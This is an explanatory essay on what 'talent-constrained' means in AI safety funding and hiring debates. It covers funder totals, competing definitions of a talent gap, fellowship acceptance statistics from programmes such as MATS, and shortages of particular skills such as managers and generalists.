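# What "talent-constrained" means in AI safety funding debates

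## What the phrase means and where it came from

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how they work inside, and look for ways to train them that leave people in control. In governance, lawyers, economists and former officials work on rules, standards and international agreements. Both kinds of work also depend on *generalists*, who do not do research themselves but handle operations, manage staff and programmes, or build up the field.

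AI companies employ many of the technical researchers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have safety teams, which work alongside the engineers who build the models. Others work at nonprofit laboratories such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Many newcomers enter through a *fellowship*, a programme lasting weeks or months in which they do a project under an experienced mentor. MATS, based in Berkeley, is one of the best known.

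Companies fund their own teams, and governments fund their own institutes. Nonprofits, fellowships and some academic work depend largely on philanthropy, most of which comes from very few funders. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, keeps a table of the main AI safety funders. The 2025 amounts in it total about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million, or roughly 72 per cent. Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million. For 2026, Manifund expects $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and that gave nothing in this area in 2025. These forecasts are uncertain. Another copy of the table, the *AI safety funder bulletin*, lists $350 million for Longview in 2026, while Manifund lists $200 million.

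Several funders often support the same organisation. FAR.AI's commitments for 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Companies sometimes contribute too. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI put money into the AI Safety Fund alongside several foundations (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). *Grantmakers* are the people who assess proposals for such funders and decide or recommend what to fund.

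Someone who wants to help the AI safety field, and who could also earn well elsewhere, can do *direct work*, which means taking a job on the problem itself as a researcher, policy analyst or operations manager. Or they can *earn to give*, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income to fund other people's work. An engineer who gives away $100,000 a year can pay for a large part of a salary at a nonprofit. Which option does more good depends on what the field lacks. A field or an organisation is *funding-constrained* if it would achieve notably more with more money. People who fund AI safety, or advise others on joining it, often say that it is "talent-constrained" instead, and listeners have usually taken this as a reason to look for a job in the field.

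### The 2015 argument

The phrase reached AI safety through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Benjamin Todd (2015) published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that November on the website of 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers advice nonprofit. He thought the movement was making a serious mistake by treating most problems as places to send money.

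Todd's explanation was partly historical. Effective altruism began with the question of how to spend money well, and its most successful organisation, GiveWell, looks for charities that can turn donations into results, so the gaps it finds are funding gaps. His example was a forum post arguing that 50 to 80 per cent of members should earn to give in the long run, mainly because the Against Malaria Foundation needs only a couple of staff and can absorb millions of dollars. Todd answered that GiveWell had picked that charity because it lacked money. Someone who started from GiveWell itself, or from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, could use the same reasoning to conclude that nearly everyone should do direct work.

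Todd also defined a cause as constrained by a talent X if one more paid worker with X would create much more progress than extra funding equal to that worker's salary. He suggested gauging this by asking leaders in the cause how they would trade off money against potential hires. His definition concerns a whole cause and one particular skill, but the shorthand "talent-constrained" omits both details.

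Todd's evidence on AI safety took up one paragraph. The Future of Humanity Institute and a similar centre at Cambridge had won large grants but might not find able researchers for all their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Other rich donors wanted to pay for safety researchers but did not see enough of them. Todd doubted that higher pay would help much, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested. Some funders were unsure that the research could make progress, and they most wanted somebody to show that it could.

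That paragraph combines several different complaints. If few people are interested, the field is short of applicants. If the skills take years to learn, there may be willing people who cannot yet do the job. If funders are waiting for someone who can show that progress is possible, the field lacks leaders, and more junior applicants would not help. Todd put all of this under one heading and based most of it on what leaders and funders believed. He also cited biomedicine, where 80,000 Hours had asked four professors how much annual funding they would trade for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions. Those answers show how much the professors valued an excellent colleague, but not how many excellent people were applying.

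Todd expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold, because most of them had only just started their careers, and Open Philanthropy planned to go from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. He knew of nothing comparable that would add people. He also thought the imbalance might last because research is hard to monitor, though he gave this reason in a note and called it especially uncertain. A donor who hires people with other aims cannot tell whether they are doing what the donor wants, so further money buys much less once everyone the donor trusts has a job. He conceded, against his own case, that anyone can fill a funding gap, whereas only people with the right skill can fill a talent gap.

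Readers took away a simpler message. *The career and the community* (2019), a blog essay, says the movement was first told that money was its main limit, and then that direct work was the most valuable path and was "talent-constrained". The essay calls this "a very misleading phrase", above all for recent graduates without skills learned on the job. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours staff added a note to the top of Todd's article saying that their use of "talent gaps" had caused confusion, that it is much more useful to name the specific skills a problem needs, and that the page might mislead anyone who read it without their later clarifications. A second note, from August 2021, refers readers to newer figures on the balance between money and people.

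### Two definitions that can disagree

In November 2018, 80,000 Hours published *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* to correct how readers had understood its career advice. The article gave a definition that 80,000 Hours and others sometimes used, under which an organisation is talent-constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to the organisation by taking the job than by earning to give.

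Jon Behar proposed a rival definition in *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* (2019). He described an organisation as talent-constrained when it offers competitive pay but still does not have the people it needs, or cannot hire them reasonably easily. He preferred this definition because it is simple, applies to any role, cause or country, and matches what most people picture when they hear the term, which is an employer looking for staff and not finding them.

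The two definitions often give the same answer, but they give different answers in two invented cases. In both cases, a dollar of donations is worth a dollar to the organisation.

In the first case, a popular institute advertises a research post at competitive pay. A good hire would be worth $500,000 a year to it beyond the salary, and a typical candidate could donate $50,000 a year from another job. Three hundred people apply, and 20 of them clear *the bar*, the lowest standard at which the institute will hire. The institute is talent-constrained on the 80,000 Hours definition, because $500,000 is ten times $50,000, but not on Behar's, because the director can choose among 20 suitable people.

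In the second case, another organisation offers competitive pay for a specialist whose work would be worth $200,000 a year beyond the salary, but nobody suitable will take the job. The only person who could do it works in finance and would donate $300,000 a year from there. This organisation is talent-constrained on Behar's definition because it cannot fill the post despite competitive pay, but not on the 80,000 Hours definition, because its only candidate helps it more as a donor.

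| | Popular institute | Unfilled post |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a hire beyond salary | $500,000 a year | $200,000 a year |
| What the candidate could donate | $50,000 a year | $300,000 a year |
| Suitable people who want the job | 20 | 0 |
| 80,000 Hours (2018) | talent-constrained | not talent-constrained |
| Behar (2019) | not talent-constrained | talent-constrained |

Todd's 2015 definition gives a different result. At a salary of $100,000, a hire at the popular institute produces six times as much as a $100,000 donation would, and a hire for the unfilled post produces three times as much. Both count as short of talent by that test, if three times as much is "much more".

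The popular institute also shows that the 80,000 Hours definition is ambiguous. Suppose the best applicant withdraws and the institute hires the runner-up, whose work is worth $480,000. The best applicant's decision to take the job was then worth only $20,000 to the institute, which is less than the $50,000 she could have donated. Whether the institute is talent-constrained depends on whether "contribute" refers to everything a hire does or only to the difference between her and the person who would otherwise have had the post. This distinction matters a lot to a job seeker. It is also unclear why the director hires only one applicant. If each of the other 19 suitable applicants would also be worth several hundred thousand dollars a year beyond their pay, the institute ought to want all of them. Something else must be stopping it, perhaps a lack of money for salaries or a lack of people to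 supervise them.

The unfilled post shows a fault that 80,000 Hours admitted in a footnote. Its example compares an organisation that needs a chief operating officer with one that needs a lead community organiser. The best operating officers could earn far more in business than the best organisers could. If the two hires would be equally valuable, and neither employer is very short of money, it makes little sense to call the second employer more talent-constrained just because organisers could donate little. A candidate's potential earnings elsewhere are a poor measure of how hard the employer finds it to hire.

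Behar's definition is also imprecise. He asked readers for help in pinning down "reasonably easily", and what counts as "competitive" depends on the comparison. He listed three benchmarks: the open market, other nonprofits, and other organisations within effective altruism. In one of his examples, a charity offers $100,000 to a candidate who could earn $75,000 elsewhere in the nonprofit sector or $150,000 at a company. If the charity fails to hire, it is talent-constrained by the nonprofit benchmark but underpaying by the company one. For a safety nonprofit that wants the same machine-learning researchers as the AI companies, the choice of benchmark may by itself determine whether it counts as talent-constrained.

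People also disagree about whether an employer that cannot afford higher salaries is short of people or short of money. The blog post *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* raises this question and asks whether the two shortages are distinct at all. Behar answered that shortages of money frequently cause shortages of people, especially where pay is low by custom. How far higher pay would bring in the missing people is a separate and harder question.

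The two definitions suit different people. A candidate deciding whether to accept a job offer or donate instead needs the comparison in the 80,000 Hours definition. An employer or funder who wants to know whether a vacancy will be hard to fill needs Behar's. Neither is much help to someone thinking of applying, because neither includes the chance of getting the job, which is one in 300 at the popular institute.

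### Degree, scope and date

Even with a definition fixed, "constrained" sounds more absolute than it is. In AI safety, more money and more people each get more work done, so calling the field talent-constrained can only mean that one more unit of talent adds more than one more unit of anything else. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI safety researchers use, contrasted this with a production line where every item has to pass through every machine, so that only speeding up the slowest machine raises output. The commenter also doubted that the difference in marginal value is large, because funders are always choosing between paying for research and paying to train newcomers, and if they choose sensibly they will move money toward whichever does more good until the two are nearly equal.

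Another commenter replied that the same mathematics covers both situations. Every limit in an optimisation problem has a dual variable, which economists call a shadow price. It is the amount by which the result would improve if the limit were one unit looser. On the factory line the shadow price is zero for every machine except the slowest. In AI safety several shadow prices are above zero at once, and it still makes sense to ask which is largest. The reply is right about the mathematics, but the complaint about evidence still stands, because ranking shadow prices requires estimates and people who use the phrase "talent-constrained" usually give none. The ranking also depends on the units, since one more researcher and one more dollar are not comparable until somebody has assigned the researcher a dollar value. Each definition is a different attempt to do this.

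*Constraints on effective altruism*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difference between talent and funding constraints with two imaginary organisations of ten staff each. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has been trying to hire for a year, but has found nobody suitable. Organisation B has under $1 million, which only just covers its costs, and cannot afford to hire the able people who write to it asking for work. A is more talent-constrained than funding-constrained, B is the reverse, and most real organisations are somewhere in between.

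An organisation can be short of money, talent, both or neither. Having less of one problem can mean having more of the other. As 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2018, a large grant lets an organisation open new posts, and hiring then becomes the harder part. But an organisation can also have both problems at once. 80,000 Hours gave the example of a group with a simple model that it could copy many times with little management, but which needs expensive staff with a rare skill that is difficult to measure. Such a group would gain a lot from both more money and more people of the right kind. Several of the employers that 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2018 reported having neither problem. The likely reasons were that they lacked managers, that coordination took too much of their time, or that they were not yet sure what their plan should be. An organisation like that will turn away both good applicants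 and large donors, so its rejected applicants are not evidence that it needs money, nor is its unspent money evidence that it needs applicants.

The answer also depends on which field and which jobs are meant. In the same clarification, 80,000 Hours judged global health to be much shorter of money than work on global catastrophic risks, which is where it places AI, so a claim about "the movement" combines fields with different needs. It added that many valuable jobs are outside the movement's own nonprofits, in universities, government and companies. Strong competition for jobs at a few well-known nonprofits is therefore weak evidence about jobs elsewhere.

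*Simultaneous Shortage and Oversupply*, a blog post from January 2019, describes the problem among programmers. The author sent an email survey to people in the movement, mostly engineers. Of the 40 who answered, 30 per cent were interested in moving to more valuable work and another 40 per cent were potentially interested. Yet programming posts in direct work stayed open for a long time, and employers struggled to fill them. The survey was small and informal, and it is easy to say one is interested in a change. Still, the findings are compatible, since the movement as a whole had plenty of programmers but particular employers could not find the ones they wanted.

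Much of the later debate follows the same pattern. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a forum post, argues that the supply of people far exceeds the number of jobs, though it allows that some subfields may have real shortages. In the comments on another post, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, one participant argues that a neglected problem can need more people even though existing organisations lack the managers to absorb them. Another asks whether, in that case, more people are needed at all or the jobs have to come first. The first point is about the size of the problem and the second about the number of jobs this year, so both can be true.

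Finally, each such claim describes a particular time. In 2018, 80,000 Hours noted that some jobs that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers could not distinguish among the best. It also warned that employers usually describe their needs for the next year or so, while someone investing in a skill has to think about the next five to 20. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd divided the movement's history into three stages, in which it mainly needed money, then talented people in general, and then specific skills and the capacity to use them.

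A change in funding can quickly change how talent-constrained a field appears. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that donors had committed $46 billion to effective altruism and that this sum had grown by about 37 per cent a year since 2015, much faster than the number of committed people. Todd illustrated the change with figures that he called semi-made-up. In 2015, a $10 billion fund could yield $200 million a year without shrinking, and employing 30 per cent of 2,500 people at $100,000 each would cost $75 million, leaving a surplus of $125 million. In 2021, with $50 billion and 7,500 people, the surplus would be $775 million. But $16.5 billion of the estimated commitments belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Without that money, Todd's method still gives a surplus, but of about $445 million, more than 40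 per cent smaller. Todd had already written in 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism* that it had probably been a mistake to talk of a "funding overhang", since a large pool of money does not make it easy for any particular project to raise some.

None of these definitions gives a reason why the right person is missing, and the reason decides what a job seeker or a donor should do about it. Someone who calls AI safety "talent-constrained" may be making any of four claims:

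- *Applicant shortage*: fewer able people apply than there are posts to fill.
- *Skills mismatch*: able people apply, but not with the skills that the open posts need.
- *Senior shortage*: too few people can set research directions, lead teams or supervise others.
- *Vetting and training limit*: organisations and funders cannot assess or develop as many newcomers as they could otherwise use.

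## Too few applicants

Comparing the number of applications with the number of posts can miss a shortage of suitable applicants. Suppose a research programme has 50 places and receives 1,000 applications, or 20 for each place. If only 40 applicants meet its standard and eight of them turn down the offer, 18 places stay empty.

People often confuse *applicants*, *suitable applicants* (those above the bar) and *takers* (suitable applicants who would accept an offer and are free to do so). In this example, the programme has 1,000 applicants, of whom 40 (4%) are suitable, and 32 of those 40 (80%) are takers. An applicant shortage exists when there are fewer takers than posts.

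The number of applications per post proves a shortage of applicants only when it falls below one, which is rare at a well-known employer. The number of suitable applicants per post is a better measure, but to calculate it an employer has to estimate how many people it would have hired if it had enough posts. Declined offers show how many suitable applicants are unwilling to take the job. Posts that stay unfilled after a serious search are the most direct sign of a shortage, though a post can also stay empty because the employer couldn't secure funding or a supervisor.

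The acceptance rate, the figure programmes publish most often, can mislead about which programmes are short of suitable people. The programme above admits 32 of 1,000 applicants, or 3.2 per cent. A programme with the same 50 places and 1,000 applicants, but with 200 suitable people, 160 of whom would accept a place, would fill every place and admit 5 per cent. The first programme would look more competitive, even though it has places left unfilled and the second has more than three takers for every place.

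Employers also share applicants. If two programmes have 30 places each and the same 40 people apply to both, each programme has more applicants than places, but at least 20 of the 60 places will stay empty.

### Entry to research

Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), the broadest recent account of hiring in the field, reviews posts and documents from roughly the past three years. Żurek reports that many research fellowships admit fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and that many leave places unfilled. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish such programmes in 2026. The acceptance rates come from her own then-unpublished research. She warns that much of her material comes from a handful of organisations, especially MATS, and that she had been in the field for only four months.

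The 50-place programme shows that a programme can accept very few of its applicants and still have empty places. But Żurek does not establish why the places stay empty. Too few applicants may meet the standard, or a programme may have desks and stipends for more fellows than its mentors want to take on. In the second case, more applicants would not fill the places.

MATS publishes enough detail to better estimate how many applicants are suitable. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. An automated screen, meant to remove people who clearly missed a minimum standard, let 1,991 through. After a scoring round, 804 reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors or research groups, called streams. The streams invited 519 people to a work test or an interview and put 189 on their ranked lists. MATS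 made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

There were more than 17 applications for each offer, but only one and a half applicants whom a stream was willing to rank. The number of suitable applicants may be higher, because a stream with room for two fellows has little reason to rank a tenth, and the scoring round removed 1,187 people before any stream could look at them. It may also be lower, if streams filled the bottom of their lists with people they did not much want.

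| Track | Applied | Ranked | Offered | Share offered | Ranked per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% | 1.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% | 2.1 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% | 1.8 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% | 1.3 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% | 2.3 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 189 | 126 | 5.7% | 1.5 |

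Applicants could choose several tracks, and each person is counted in every track they chose. The policy track had a lower acceptance rate than the theory track, but it also had fewer ranked people per offer. Technical governance had the lowest ratio, with 25 ranked people for 20 offers. These numbers are small, and the last column cannot fall below one because MATS made offers only to people whom a stream had ranked. A track that lacked people would have a ratio near one and unfilled places, but MATS does not report the number of places in each track. It also does not report how many people declined offers, but it says a cohort has about 120 fellows, which is close to the 126 offers and suggests that few did.

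Other research fellowships report similar rates. Pivotal puts its acceptance rate at roughly 3.5 per cent in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a guide for people who are unsure whether to apply. In an earlier round, ERA, a summer fellowship on existential risks, took 31 people from 631 applications, or 4.9 per cent. MATS tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4 to 7 per cent. The range is that wide partly because the rate depends on which applicants are counted. In the comment thread *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, someone from MATS gives the rate for summer 2025 as 4.3 per cent of everyone who completed the first stage, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage. A programme with a longer form will report a higher acceptance rate for the same intake, because fewer people finish it.

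Interest has grown quickly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts 878 completed applications for its seventh cohort and 2,210 for its tenth. However, about 26 per cent of applicants to the tenth cohort said they had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). Żurek's figure of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows also counts some people more than once, because fellows move between programmes. Chris Clay's alumni study, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, another research programme, and 13 who had gone between the governance fellowships at GovAI and ERA.

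Programmes have also added places. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, and Anthropic has taken more than 200 people through its fellows programme since early 2025. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

People who finish a fellowship become the applicants for junior research jobs. Żurek cites a MATS figure that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but she doubts that shorter or remote programmes do as well. Even if only half of the 2026 fellows stay, at least 1,000 people will be looking for work in a small field in one year. She knew of no good estimate of the field's size later than 2023, so it is unclear how many of them it can employ. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, interviewed hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They said their main difficulty was finding people who can lead work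 independently, and did not describe a lack of junior candidates.

### The 80,000 Hours arithmetic

80,000 Hours argued in its 2018 article on talent gaps that employers can be desperate for people and still reject most applicants. A typical application process accepts between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire as the average would accept between 3 and 30 per cent. With 200 applicants and an ordinary rate of 2 per cent, the usual employer hires four people, while the keener one hires 12 and rejects 188.

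The calculation assumes that an employer that is more eager to hire can take on more people. This is true of a fellowship that can add places, as ERA did when its applicants were better than it had expected, but an institute with one vacancy and 200 applicants will accept 0.5% of them however badly it needs someone.

For an applicant, the difference between 3 and 9 per cent is still large. If the chances at different employers were independent, ten applications at 3 per cent would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one offer, and ten at 9 per cent would give 61 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, because someone far below the bar at one fellowship is probably below it at the next. A commenter on Pivotal's guide suspects that a minority of applicants have a very good chance while most have almost none, and that this gets more extreme as the number of applicants grows.

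The arithmetic shows that a rejected applicant has learned little about whether the field is short of people. An employer with ten suitable people for every post also rejects more than 90 per cent of applicants, so a high rejection rate is about as likely with a shortage as without one. The calculation therefore adds nothing to the independent reasons 80,000 Hours had for thinking that certain skills were scarce.

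### Why counting applicants is weak evidence

In the same article, 80,000 Hours suggested that organisations publish their usual ratio of applicants to hires so that people could plan. One reader welcomed the idea because somebody who knew that 1,000 people competed for 50 posts a year would not rely too much on getting one. Another objected that the ratio is a very poor measure of how competitive a job is, since Walmart in Washington, DC, accepts about 2.6 per cent of its applicants. The same reader added that the typical applicant's experience does not matter either, because if the ten best candidates for an operations job each have 15 years of experience, a median of less than one year across all applicants is misleading.

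Żurek compares the fellowships with Ivy League universities, but the fellowships' acceptance rates resemble Walmart's about as closely. An acceptance rate depends on how many people apply, which depends on how well known the employer is, how long the form takes and what other options applicants have. These factors have little to do with how many applicants could do the work.

80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers about its job board for its *Half-year update* on the second half of 2025, and concluded that the volume of weaker candidates from the board had risen since 2024. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, the board still supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. The number of applications can therefore grow substantially while the number of suitable people barely changes.

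Some rejected applicants might have done well. At MATS, 90 per cent of applicants passed the initial screen, although MATS set that screen low on purpose. MATS (2026) reported that the information in applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, depending on the cohort. The people just below the cutoff are therefore probably not much worse than those just above it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes, makes the same argument and found that none of them had published any follow-up of its rejected applicants. Without such a follow-up, estimates of the number of suitable applicants depend on the programmes' own selection decisions.

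The size of a shortage also depends on where the bar is set, and the bar can move. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, the first time it opened applications to all, and 4.3 per cent by summer 2025. The MATS commenter says that fellows' technical ability rose throughout, judging by mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test. MATS's later analysis supports this less clearly. In the four cohorts before summer 2026, the average mentor rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, while the number of completed applications ranged from 878 to 1,454. Mentors may have become stricter as fellows improved, which would keep ratings flat while the bar rose, or the extra applicants may mostly have been below the bar.

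Pivotal's rough guess, by contrast, is that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes have held steady for about two years because capacity grew with interest, and that the weakest person admitted is about as good as before. If that is right, the number of places more than doubled without exhausting the supply of suitable people, which is decent evidence against a shortage at that level. But this is one programme's guess about its own selection.

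Some suitable people never apply. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2018 that it often saw people rule themselves out of jobs that would have suited them, and Pivotal worries that a published acceptance rate of 3.5 per cent puts off strong candidates. Pivotal's guide has a calculator with invented cases, including an undergraduate who might be put off by a 2 per cent chance of success. The fellowship pays £7,500, the undergraduate values the benefit to their career and to the world at another £8,000, and they would give up £3,000 from part-time work, so a place is worth £12,500 to them. A 2 per cent chance of a place is therefore worth £250, which is more than the value of the time it takes to apply, which they put at £80, so they should apply.

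The second is a professional with a 10 per cent chance. A place would bring £7,500 and £10,000 of other benefits but cost £16,000 in salary, a gain of £1,500. A 10 per cent chance of that gain is worth £150, while the three hours spent on the form cost £180. The professional is five times as likely to get in as the first applicant, but should not apply unless the form is shorter or the fellowship offers its higher senior rate. If real applicants reason in this way, popularity fills the applicant pool with people who have little to lose, and the shortage of suitable applicants can get worse as the total rises.

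### Where a shortage is plausible

A shortage of applicants is more plausible in governance than in technical research. Żurek found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, and perhaps several hundred people finish them each year. Most received plenty of applications, but at least a few took fewer people than they could, which she thinks may be because too few applicants met the basic requirements. Her evidence is again her own unpublished research.

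The jobs that follow the fellowships have stricter entry conditions than the fellowships themselves. Work on American policy usually means living in Washington at least part-time, and work on EU policy means Brussels. Some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance, and others a degree in law or public policy. An able researcher in Nairobi or Warsaw may be one of 2,000 applicants to a fellowship and still be unable to take a post at an American agency. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), a forum post, describes a similar group among rejected fellowship applicants, who may well be suitable but cannot get a visa, live in the wrong place or cannot come at the right time. Strict entry conditions can therefore cause a shortage of takers even when there is a worldwide surplus of interested people.

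The number of people who apply for government posts is harder to establish. Żurek found almost no public information on the hiring needs of policy and governance organisations, and the most comprehensive post she could find was from 2023. 80,000 Hours pointed to many jobs outside the movement's own nonprofits. Because newcomers tend to apply to organisations they have heard of, this makes a shortage of applicants in government and universities more likely, but it doesn't show how many people apply.

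The few figures for academic routes do not suggest a shortage of applicants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes a highly competitive process and says that the top awards went to students ranked in the top 1 per cent of applicants. A doctoral award funds a student's university study, though, so competition for it reveals little about how many people apply for lectureships.

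InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes LinkedIn's chief executive as saying that vacancies related to AI safety rose 91 per cent in 12 months. The category includes policy staff who work on child safety, and the report gives no number of applicants. The growth in vacancies would produce a shortage only if the number of applicants grew more slowly, and in technical research the number of newcomers has also been growing fast.

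On present evidence, junior technical research has no shortage of applicants, either for fellowships or for the jobs that follow them. A shortage is plausible for governance posts with requirements on nationality, location or training, though the evidence is thin. It is unclear whether most government and academic posts have too few applicants. Żurek reports that many generalist posts attract hundreds of applicants, but that employers find almost none of them suitable.

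## Applicants without the skills the jobs need

A field with more able people than jobs can still have empty posts because of a *skills mismatch*, in which too few applicants have the skills that some jobs need. Suppose that 60 research posts and 40 management posts open in one year, and that 300 able people apply, 290 of them trained as researchers and 10 as managers. There are three applicants for every post, yet 30 management posts stay empty and 230 researchers do not find a job.

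An employer cannot tell a skills mismatch from an applicant shortage by looking at its own vacancy, because in both cases too few suitable people applied. In a mismatch, the wider field still has able people left over, so some of them could retrain, or employers could change what the posts require. The field has to bring in new people when there is an applicant shortage, because nobody is left over.

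The claim depends on what "able" means. If it means good enough for the post, every mismatch is an applicant shortage by definition. So it has to mean something wider, such as good enough for some other job in the field. Entry conditions such as nationality are a separate matter, since training can't help an applicant meet them.

### The four profiles of 2018

In its 2018 article on talent gaps, 80,000 Hours argued that problem areas are rarely short of talent in general and are usually short of specific skills. It listed four kinds of people that work on AI then lacked:

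- machine-learning researchers, above all those able to open up new lines of work, who understood AI safety;
- people who could run the operations of an academic institute or a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff, and who understood the long-term issues around AI;
- strategy and policy researchers who could do "disentanglement research", which roughly means working out what the questions are in a field that has not yet settled its basic concepts;
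- people with the expertise and career record for influential government posts who also knew about the issue and were dedicated to it.

Three of the four profiles combine a professional skill with knowledge of AI safety. 80,000 Hours thought that such narrow requirements were often the reason for a talent gap. The more specific the profile, the harder it is to hire for, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people cannot easily contribute. For example, the article said that work on meat grown from cells seemed to be held back by a lack of outstanding scientists, and very few people can do that job. Someone who fails to get a job in AI safety may therefore be very talented in other ways.

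80,000 Hours attributed the mismatch mainly to large funders moving into its priority areas from 2014, which made demand for certain key posts grow faster than the number of people who could fill them. It can take ten years to gain the skills a new post requires.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

The most detailed attempt to name the missing skills in technical research came from MATS. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. They sorted researchers into three types. *Connectors* produce new ideas and link theory to experiments, and MATS gave Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research as an example. *Iterators*, such as Ethan Perez of Anthropic, run experiments quickly and learn from each result. *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects and explaining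 the work to others.

| Employer or funder in 2024 | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |
| Universities | Iterators | Connectors |

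The companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to work through it. Most small organisations had formed around one connector's ideas and had little use for a second connector. They could usually do without amplifiers too, because they had little money and the founders managed the staff. At around 20 staff, the founders could no longer do this alone, and the organisations began to look for managers.

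MATS found that few organisations wanted to hire connectors, while apparently large numbers of aspiring connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes. One interviewee, asked whether another ideas person would help, said there were a lot of them and that many did not have very good ideas. Funders of independent researchers likewise said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on established research directions and fewer speculative new ones. Those applicants may not have lacked any skill, but they wanted to do different work from what funders wanted to pay for, and more training would not have changed that.

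Managers, or "amplifiers", are plentiful in the wider job market, but too few were moving into AI safety, and too few of the field's technical staff were becoming managers. MATS decided to favour iterators in its admissions and to avoid criteria that would screen out amplifiers.

Commenters on the report pointed out some limits of these findings. One compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A person with a good new idea may be most useful founding an organisation, and no current employer has a vacancy for that. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need. It also left governance employers out of the ranking because it had too little data on them, and it found that interviewees disagreed in their predictions about future needs.

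It is also unclear whether the rankings reflect how many people of each type employers want or how much each hire is worth. A commenter who spoke for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, objected that managers were the team's most important hire at the time. MATS answered that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, and that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 iterators, ten amplifiers and one or two connectors. An employer can therefore want five times as many iterators as amplifiers while gaining more from the next amplifier than from the next iterator, so a job seeker would be wrong to read "iterators first" as a ranking of how much each type is worth.

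MATS Research held another 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025, this time including some people in governance. Technical employers still preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the everyday running of experiments. Demand for amplifiers was also growing, especially for people who can turn technical work into policy. John Teichman, who did the interviews, commented that the AI companies still wanted iterators but expected AI to replace much of that skill within a few years. He said they were looking for iterators with exceptional *research taste*, the ability to tell which projects are worth doing.

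The interviewees also said that the AI companies divide safety work between researchers who test new methods and other staff who build those methods into products without making the products worse at coding or following instructions. The second job requires senior software engineering skills that people mostly learn over years in industry, and the companies tend to fill it from their own engineers. Someone can therefore finish a good research fellowship and still lack the skills for a large part of the companies' safety work.

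This shift makes it risky to train for whatever employers ask for today. According to MATS, becoming a connector takes years of reading and argument, so a student who gave up conceptual work in 2024 because nobody was hiring for it may regret that by 2028. However, the forecast comes from the same kind of interview as the earlier ranking, and Teichman said MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up.

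### The shortage of generalists

By 2026, the main claim of a mismatch between applicants and jobs was about generalists. That April, Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, and Constellation, a shared workplace for people in the field, announced a residency to train them. The announcement, *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, describes the shortage of competent generalists as one of the field's largest gaps, and as a greater constraint at present than the shortage of researchers. It does not strongly claim that a generalist does more good than a researcher.

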